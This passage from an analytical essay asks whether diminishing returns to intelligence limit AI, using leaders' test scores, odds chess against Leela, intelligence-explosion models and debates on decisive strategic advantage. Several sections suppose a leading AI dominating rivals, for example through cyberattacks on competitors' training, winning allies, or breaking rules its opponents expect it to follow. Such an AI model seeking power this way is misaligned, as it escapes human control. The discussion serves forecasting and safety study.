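| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population. The test cannot identify the top 0.1%, because its highest score, 9, covers roughly the top 4%. Still, the leaders' averages are far below 9, and doctors outscore people who earn three times as much.

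The same figures give Gwern some support. From the smallest companies to the largest, chief executives' scores rise by less than half a standard deviation while their pay nearly triples. Neither pattern isolates the effect of ability, since ambition, family and luck also affect who gets these jobs. Nobody in the data is as far above average as a chess program is above Carlsen, so the table is weak evidence about a mind well outside the human range.

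### Strategy over years

Barak and Edelman explain the Swedish figures by arguing that extra ability helps less as plans get longer. They accept that AI will far surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science, where somebody can judge each piece of work on its own. But a strategy for a company or a country takes years to judge and depends on many people who are hard to predict. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb and more intelligence no longer helps. They therefore expect an AI engineer to have a much larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

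They also think long-range strategy is hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so a system rewarded only at the end will have few successes to learn from. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, but a company cannot relaunch the same product in the same market a million times.

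Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since produced models that complete tasks lasting many hours, but most of those tasks have results that a test or a person can check, which is where Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well.

A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none will. Another pointed out that scientists pursue long programmes too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. A further difficulty is that an agent can do well over the long run without a long-range plan. A chess program can win by picking a slightly better move than its opponent would, waiting for the reply and calculating again, without working out the whole game in advance.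 Similarly, a company that made slightly better decisions than its rivals every week could pull ahead of them, even if nobody there could forecast the next decade.

Barak and Edelman's best reply is that the rival would be a person with AI help. They imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. If most of AI's advantage comes from short tasks, both firms have most of it. Chess is a discouraging precedent for the human chief executive, since according to Gwern, a human partner no longer improved a program's play by 2018. How far that precedent applies to companies depends on whether running one is more like playing chess or forecasting an election.

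### Chess with missing pieces

Power also depends on resources, and an AI might begin with far fewer than the people it competes with. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one of its pieces, test how far skill can make up for having fewer resources.

Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, for such games, and it has played more than a million of them online. The Nakamura match in the table below is from *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers. The Lenderman match is from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and the rook games are from its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The other two rows are from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Times are for the whole game, with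 a few seconds added for each move.

| Missing piece | Time | Human side | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, among the world's best | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | Players in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
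| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen | 1 min | Leading online players at this speed | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

An extra rook is normally decisive between masters, so these results are remarkable. But time matters almost as much as the missing piece. After adjusting for the strength of the opposition, Leela Chess Zero puts the program's performance at rook odds at 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference of nearly 600 points came from giving the humans more time. The project estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it gives up a rook and about 2600 when it gives up a knight. Both ratings are far below its strength with a full set of pieces.

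Leela can still lose when its handicap is larger. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead against Leela when it gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast chess players, won by 20 points to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

Leela avoids trades and keeps the position complicated. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that it is better to have eight units against nine than four against five, and every even trade makes the ratio worse. More pieces on the board also give the human more chances to go wrong. In the slow rook games, nobody beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, measured by a stronger program, and some players lost with 90% or more.

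Playing well at knight odds took new methods as well as skill at ordinary chess. In March 2024, David Navara beat an early version of Leela at knight odds, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. By December the team had trained a network specifically for odds games, and Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won one game against it, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

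More computation can make a chess program play worse when its search assumes too strong an opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested Leela at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the usual search method, Leela won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000. That method assumes the opponent will find the best replies, so the longer it searches, the less it exploits mistakes that a weaker player is likely to make. Joshi's version stops updating its prediction of the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, but keeps searching for its own best moves. It won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three settings.

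### What the board leaves out

The handicaps are smaller than they look. By the usual count, each side begins with 39 points of material, of which a rook is worth five and the queen nine. Without a rook, Leela still has 87% of its opponent's material, and without its queen, 77%. An AI system on a few rented computers would have a tiny fraction of a government's resources, and no odds match tests a disadvantage that large.

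Both players can also see the whole board. In a war or a business dispute, each side hides what it has, and a cleverer agent may be working from false information. The rules of chess never change during a game, and Leela has had millions of games to learn them. A person who is losing at chess cannot call in allies, switch off the opponent or decline to play. Some of these differences might favour the AI, which could also look for allies or break rules that its opponents expect it to follow.

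People also choose how fast a chess game goes. If they can take months over a decision, the slow games are a better guide than the fast ones. In a cyberattack, where programs act within seconds, even the one-minute games may overstate how well people would do.

The disadvantage of starting with fewer resources can also grow much faster than it does in chess. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every fighter can shoot at every enemy. In his model, an army's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. An army with 87% of the enemy's numbers needs fighters about 1.3 times as effective to match the enemy's strength, and an army with 1% needs fighters 10,000 times as effective. Real battles fit the model only loosely.

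### Strength in numbers

Software can make up a shortage of numbers by copying itself onto more machines. Training a Go champion means starting with millions of children and waiting at least 15 years, Gwern writes, while another AlphaZero needs only another computer. A system no cleverer than a person could therefore matter a great deal. (Whether a million copies count as one agent affects who holds power, not how much work they can do.)

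Copying also changes the returns to computation on hard problems. An agent with 1,000 times more computation can add about ten elements to a single problem that takes $2^n$ steps, or it can solve 1,000 separate problems of the original size. The first gain is tiny, but in the second case output grows in proportion to computation. Most of an economy's work, such as repairing programs, reading scans and answering letters, consists of separate problems of moderate size.

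Noah Smith develops this point on Noahpinion. The number of people depends on birth rates, but a society can build more data centres and robots by reinvesting part of what it produces. Each person could then direct many machines, and output could rise even if no machine were cleverer than the cleverest people.

Adding copies also brings diminishing returns. If a tenth of a job has to happen in a fixed order, no number of copies can finish the job more than ten times faster. Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes, so a thousand of them reading the same scan may be no better than one. More copies are also little use when the work is waiting for a permit, a clinical trial or scarce machines. In 2026, Smith thought AI was already smarter than people in many respects, but he saw no significant disruption of employment and only decent growth in productivity. He quotes the writer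 Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions.

Smith expects some of the largest gains to come from knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The method consists of many small tricks, and no single employee knows them all. If a factory's owner allowed it to watch the whole factory through cameras and sensors, an AI might gather such tricks and test improvements without being especially clever.

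## Do diminishing returns rule out runaway self-improvement?

An owner who can copy an AI engineer can set some of the copies to work on AI research. If they build a better system, copies of that system can take over the work and build an even better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Whether it speeds up or slows to a stop depends on the returns to intelligence in AI research specifically.

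*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) opens by quoting I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines surpassed people at designing machines. Good did not say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. If the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, the second 5% better than the first, the third 2.5% better than the second, and so on, every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the human designers.

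### Two calculations against an explosion

Ramez Naam set out his calculations in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, which Gwern quotes at length. In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, and a human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. Naam reasons that this AI could design a mind of intelligence $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, only about 70% of its own.

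This rule contradicts Naam's starting point. It implies that a team of intelligence 1 could design only a mind of intelligence 1, but he starts with a team that has built a mind of intelligence 2. His second post avoids the problem by assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence being designed, a designer of intelligence $A$ then produces a mind of intelligence $2\sqrt{A}$. Successive machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and they keep improving but never pass 4. Naam reports finding a similar limit for almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly.

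In his post for Princeton CITP, Edward Felten starts from the straight-line rise of chess ratings. If designing machines is like this, the speed of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \log A.$$

The solution grows roughly as $t\log t$, only slightly faster than linearly. A machine that began by improving at one unit a year would be improving at only nine units a year after a thousand years. Felten grants that nobody can know for sure whether machine design follows this pattern, and his chess evidence depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic.

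### Copies, computation and accumulated work

Gwern points out that Naam's first result can't be right, because an AI can always "design" a system exactly as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. Naam also holds computation fixed. The same diminishing returns can mean that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, so an AI that can buy, earn or steal more computers may keep improving.

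Good's argument also does not require improvement to go on forever. A machine four times as capable as the entire team that built it would be an enormous change even if nothing better followed. Gwern compares this to a runaway train, which can escape its driver's control without approaching the speed of light.

Naam's limit also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss: each generation gets a fixed amount of time and starts its design from nothing. Suppose instead that designers keep what their predecessors achieved. Let the total work needed to reach intelligence $A$ be $A^p$, and let a system of intelligence $A$ work at rate $A$. Then

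$$\frac{d(A^p)}{dt} = A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{1}{p}A^{2-p}.$$

With squared difficulty, $p = 2$ and the right-hand side is a constant, one half, so intelligence grows linearly and without limit but does not explode. If better systems also attract more computation, in proportion to $A$, work proceeds at rate $A^2$ and growth becomes exponential. Squared difficulty is therefore compatible with a ceiling, linear growth or exponential growth, depending on the other assumptions.

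Toby Walsh had made the related point that an AI might improve itself infinitely often and still gain only a bounded amount, as $1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots$ never exceeds 2. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered that $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \dots$ also has shrinking terms, but its sum grows without limit. The sum grows very slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Whether the total gain is bounded therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish.

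### The returns parameter

Recent work usually describes this with a single number, the returns parameter $r$, in the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

Here $A$ is the system's current capability, $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ determines how the speed of improvement depends on $A$. If $r = 1$, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement. If $r = 0.5$, doubling capability raises the speed by only 41%, and if $r = 1.5$, it raises it by 183%. Starting from $A = 1$ with $k = 1$, the solution for any $r$ other than 1 is

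$$A(t) = \bigl[1 + (1-r)t\bigr]^{1/(1-r)},$$

and for $r = 1$ it is the ordinary exponential $e^t$.

| $r$ | Capability at time 1 | At time 1.9 | At time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 55 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite since time 2 |

When $r$ is between 0 and 1, returns diminish, but capability still grows without limit and at an increasing speed. The speed rises less than in proportion to capability, so the percentage gain per year falls. When $r$ is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, which is what "explosion" usually means in these models. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion here when they apply to the feedback from $A$ to its own speed of improvement, which is what $r < 1$ means, but not when they apply only elsewhere in the process.

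### Harder ideas and more researchers

Economists have known for a long time that ideas get harder to find. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of research in which

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is now the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The positive number $\beta$ measures how much harder further progress gets as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1-\beta$, which is below 1, so there can be no explosion.

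AI changes this if it can do the research. Let $C$ be the computation available for running AI researchers and $A$ their efficiency, so that the total labour is $L = CA$. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

With computation fixed, $r = 1+\lambda-\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.8, $r$ is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate falls. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, $r$ is 1.2 and growth runs away. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but in the second the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

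Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, because $A$ measures how many researchers a given set of computers can run, not how clever they are. AI researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer, so the model may understate what is possible.

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, shows how the two effects can compare. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* as evidence that ideas get harder to find: between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain the doublings rose 18-fold. That is a little over four doublings of research effort. But over the same 43 years chips went through about 21 doublings. If the engineers had been programs whose numbers doubled whenever chips did, their numbers would have grown about five times as fast as Moore's law required. In the model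 above, a famous case of ideas getting harder to find therefore has $r$ above 1. (The calculation leaves out the factories, which take years and billions of dollars to build.)

### Growth that never reaches infinity

Researchers who use these equations expect them to fail before the date at which a quantity such as intelligence would become infinite, just as an exponential model of a rabbit population fails when the food runs out. Ord argues that even in the idealised mathematics, infinity is harder to reach than the $r$ model suggests.

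One reason is that $kA^r$ is only one possible formula. Another is $dA/dt = A\log A$, which could arise if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Starting from 2, capability reaches about 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and $2.7\times10^{16}$ at time 4. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite at every time, whereas in the $r$ model any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

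Ord's main correction concerns the time each cycle of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Researchers, human or artificial, have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next one. If every cycle takes six months, five years allows only ten, and ten finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large they are. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a process must complete infinitely many cycles before then, so the cycles have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length is finite.

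Ray Solomonoff described a runaway process in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which point infinitely many doublings have taken place.

If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months, and each one after that takes a month. After four years computers are 64 times faster instead of infinitely fast. After five years they are about 260,000 times faster.

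Ord expects something like this minimum to apply to AI. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software around a model, can take seconds, but they probably run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Training a better model takes months, and developing new chip-making machines can take decades. He suggests growth might accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, continue at a fast exponential rate once they can't get much shorter, and finally level off.

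Self-improvement could level off for several reasons. Even a perfect reasoner would have limits, since it would still need experiments and could lose an unbalanced game. But progress might stop much earlier, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can achieve, or because nobody has the data to teach some skills. A particular starting system might also get stuck before reaching any of these limits. An explosion that ends at the limits of neural networks would leave a very different world from one that ends at the limits of physics, and we can't tell from today's value of $r$ which is more likely.

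None of this makes fast self-improvement safe, as Ord stresses. Even if AI research became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, each year would bring ten years of progress.

### What the measurements suggest

To estimate whether an explosion is likely, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, separates two kinds of progress that the $r$ model combines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computation. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

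In Tadepalli's model an explosion needs both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but a fixed amount of computation has to stretch across all of them. For each kind he calculates a ratio of progress to the growth in research effort. Growth runs away only if both ratios exceed 1. (They are not values of $r$, although the threshold is the same.)

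| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

Tadepalli gets the efficiency figure by comparing two growth rates. He estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two rates, measured in logarithms, is 1.07. For the capability figure, he starts with METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, he then estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. This estimate will be too optimistic if real AI research contains more long or awkward tasks than the tests do.

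The 49% is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both ratios exceeded 1, with inputs drawn from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency figure is also sensitive to assumptions. It would fall from 1.07 to 0.84 if research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Published estimates of efficiency progress range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and Tadepalli finds that this uncertainty matters more than all the others combined.

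Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research has to become each time AI improves, using Epoch AI's capabilities index to measure improvement. By their estimates, one more point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and a given percentage increase in research effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. So self-improvement can sustain itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

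This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, although they think it is getting stronger. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times for its own staff.

Ord's mathematics is another reason to be cautious about all these figures. Whether growth eventually runs away depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of improvement, and measurements cover only a short stretch of it. This year's ratio is evidence for an explosion if it is above 1 and against one if it is below 1, but it isn't conclusive either way.

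### Computation as a bottleneck

Tadepalli counts the computation needed to run AI researchers but not the computation they need for experiments. This omission could be serious, because a million AI researchers with good ideas might still have to wait for time on the same computers to test them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computation. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough extra thought can replace experiments, for example by choosing them better or running them on smaller models. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research. If researchers and computation are equally important and computation is fixed, even infinitely many researchers would only double the speed of research with $\sigma = 0.5$, but could raise it 16-fold with $\sigma = 0.8$. A bottleneck that rules out an explosion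 may therefore still allow a very large acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, and they examined how much more of it the labs used per employee. The simplest version of their model gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means computation would not be much of a bottleneck.

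Their other version assumes that useful experiments must get bigger as the largest models do. The scarce input is then the number of experiments near that scale, and the estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

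The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently, the estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89, across the threshold. They also had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computation for research as for training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computation as its final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference is too large to ignore.

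Bottlenecks can also appear inside the software. Suppose a training method has two parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates that part's computation, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until little improvement remains possible in the easy part. They also think AI might improve very quickly at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving nearly as fast at most other work.

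### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons: such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, energy and materials are finite, and intelligence has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

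Population growth shows why he asks for so much evidence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth that reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched the past well, and population growth kept accelerating for a few more years. Then birth rates fell, and the world's population in 2026 was a little over eight billion.

Thorstad finds the same weakness in the philosopher David Chalmers's defence of the hypothesis. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. As Thorstad replies, this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

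Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort spent improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, $r$ is 2. Bostrom supported the assumption about recalcitrance with Moore's law, supposing that chips had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. He is wrong about the effort, which rose 18-fold, as Thorstad says. But in Jones's model, assuming no duplicated work, correcting for this only lowers $r$ from 2 to about 1.8.

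His other objection to Bostrom is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Better chips might multiply the number of AI researchers without making any of them much cleverer. That could still lead to a labour explosion, but Bostrom and Chalmers were arguing for an intelligence explosion.

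Thorstad's case is therefore a good reason not to be confident in a long explosion that ends far beyond human ability, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. A tenfold acceleration lasting three years would not meet his definition, and much less extraordinary evidence would make it plausible. He sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he says deserve serious consideration.

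### What complexity theory adds to the estimates

Felten described the returns to machine design as a question in computational complexity theory. To answer it that way, someone would have to define the AI design problem precisely, decide what its size $n$ represents, and prove how the work grows with $n$. None of the estimates of $r$ or related quantities uses such a result. They rely on staff numbers, prices, test scores and engineers' reports, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not change any of the estimates.

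If the work needed to reach intelligence $A$ grows as $A^p$ and designers build on earlier work, $r$ is $2-p$ with computation fixed, so a well-supported value for $p$ would be extremely useful. Naam's calculation doesn't provide one, because he chose $p = 2$ by analogy with chemistry. No theorem connects the running time of a chemical simulation with the effort of improving an AI, and even a proof that finding the best possible design is NP-hard would not show how hard it is to find a slightly better one.

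Theory does set limits for some components. A program that sorts a list by comparing its items needs about $n\log n$ comparisons, and good methods already achieve this, so self-improvement can't reduce that number much. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n\times n$ matrices, and no method can take fewer than about $n^2$, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that bound leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement over the textbook method, though practical methods may never get close to it.

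Complexity theory is much more informative about what a successful explosion could accomplish. In Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum, computers become about 260,000 times faster in five years, or 18 doublings. On a problem that takes $2^n$ steps, the same program could then handle only 18 more elements in the same time. The problem's hardness would not have slowed the explosion unless building the next computer required solving larger cases of it.

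## Do diminishing returns keep one system from dominating?

If each improvement to an AI system makes the next one harder, a developer with a small lead can't make it overwhelming just by letting the system improve itself. This is the usual argument that low returns to intelligence would let many intelligences persist. It is valid in a simple model of two identical developers, but not if one of them owns most of the computers or uses a short lead to stop the other.

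### What a single ruler would need

A singleton, as Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. But the trend is uneven. The United Nations has almost four times as many members as in 1945, partly because empires broke up.

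A singleton could arise if one agent gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In 2014 Bostrom set the threshold at "complete world domination". The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to rule the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of KatjaGrace's (2014) reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought America could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Even an enormous technological lead may not be decisive, and its owner may choose not to use it.

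### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI could suddenly overtake everybody else. Their blog posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools secret, uses them to build better tools, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries.

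Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video-conferencing and hypertext. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

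Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He compared weak loops to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest, so his money never compounds. Faster computers likewise helped the engineers who designed Intel's chips only a little, because they still thought at the same speed, unlike the AI researchers in Solomonoff's example.

Hanson expected many winners for reasons that have little to do with diminishing returns. He listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaked information, shared standards, antitrust law and firms' need for one another's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival on Earth, while farming and industry had much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly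 powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each got some forecasts wrong. Large companies with enormous computing bills built the leading systems, and a commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with resources. Hanson guessed that software copies of human brains would arrive before hand-coded AI. Nobody yet knows whether leaks and trade would keep rivals close in capability once AI does nearly all AI research.

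### Two identical developers

Suppose two developers both follow the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, with the same $k$ and the same $r$, but one started a time $L$ before the other. Dividing the equation by $A$ gives each developer's percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r-1}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the exponent $r-1$ is negative, so the leader's capability grows at a lower percentage rate than the follower's, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1. If $r = 1$, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio stays at $e^{kL}$. If $r$ is above 1, the leader's capability grows at a higher percentage rate and the ratio grows without limit. The table shows this ratio for $L = 1$, $k = 1$ and a follower that starts at a capability of 1.

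| $r$ | At time 0 | At time 0.9 | At time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 121 | leader infinite since time 1 |

This is the best support for the step from low returns to plurality, but it supports less than it appears to. With $r = 0.5$, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls toward 1, but the difference between them grows from 1.25 to 6.25. The leader also reaches every level of capability exactly one unit of time before the follower, whatever the value of $r$. If some level is enough to disable a rival's computers, diminishing returns do not shorten the period in which only the leader can do it.

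The result also requires the developers to be identical. Suppose one of them has a permanently higher $k$ because it owns more computers. For $r$ below 1, the head start gradually stops mattering and the ratio settles at

$$\left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/(1-r)}.$$

Diminishing returns erase a head start, but a developer with a lasting advantage in resources still ends up ahead. If $k_1$ is twice $k_2$, the richer developer ends up 4 times as capable with $r = 0.5$ and 32 times as capable with $r = 0.8$.

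An explosion might not widen the gap forever either. In the version of Solomonoff's example in which no doubling takes less than a month, a six-month lead at first amounts to less than one doubling. Once both developers are doubling every month, the lead stays at six doublings, or a factor of 64.

### Millidge's case for many AIs

Beren Millidge (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that any AI will gain a decisive advantage. One is that AIs may improve slowly compared with the gaps between rivals. If capability doubles every $D$ months, a lead of $L$ months makes the leader $2^{L/D}$ times as capable. A three-month lead therefore makes it 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes six months, and 8 times as capable if doubling takes one month. Millidge estimates that training a new model takes three to six months, so a close race leaves time for few training cycles. He grants that an AI might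 improve faster by learning new skills without retraining.

He also thinks returns to self-improvement are probably diminishing, though he calls his evidence circumstantial. Part of that evidence is the scaling laws, which are a poor guide because they don't measure how much a better AI speeds up research. He treats Moore's law as a counterexample to diminishing returns, though Thorstad's figures show that the research behind it grew a great deal. The more direct estimates of the feedback in AI research are near the threshold for an intelligence explosion or somewhat below it, with wide uncertainty.

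A leader must also turn ability into power before its rivals catch up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack on competitors' training would be the quickest way, and he suspects a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at such attacks. Winning elections or buying up all the world's computers would probably take longer than a lead of a few months would last.

Millidge's most interesting argument is that weaker powers will form coalitions against a leader, as players do in strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps gaining strength and wins, but human opponents anticipate this and unite against the leader. A leader with 30% of the world's power can beat any single rival with 10%, but not seven of them at once. Millidge expects the alliances to settle into two evenly matched blocs, or occasionally three.

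The coalition has to form in time, and its members have to trust one another more than they trust the leader. The second- to tenth-strongest states could have combined against the United States after 1991 but didn't, partly because several were its allies. A leading AI could similarly win allies by offering some rivals a share of the gains. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the stronger claim that coalitions will always offset the leader's technology. Even if Millidge is right, a world of two blocs would be very different from one of many independent intelligences.

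### Using a temporary lead

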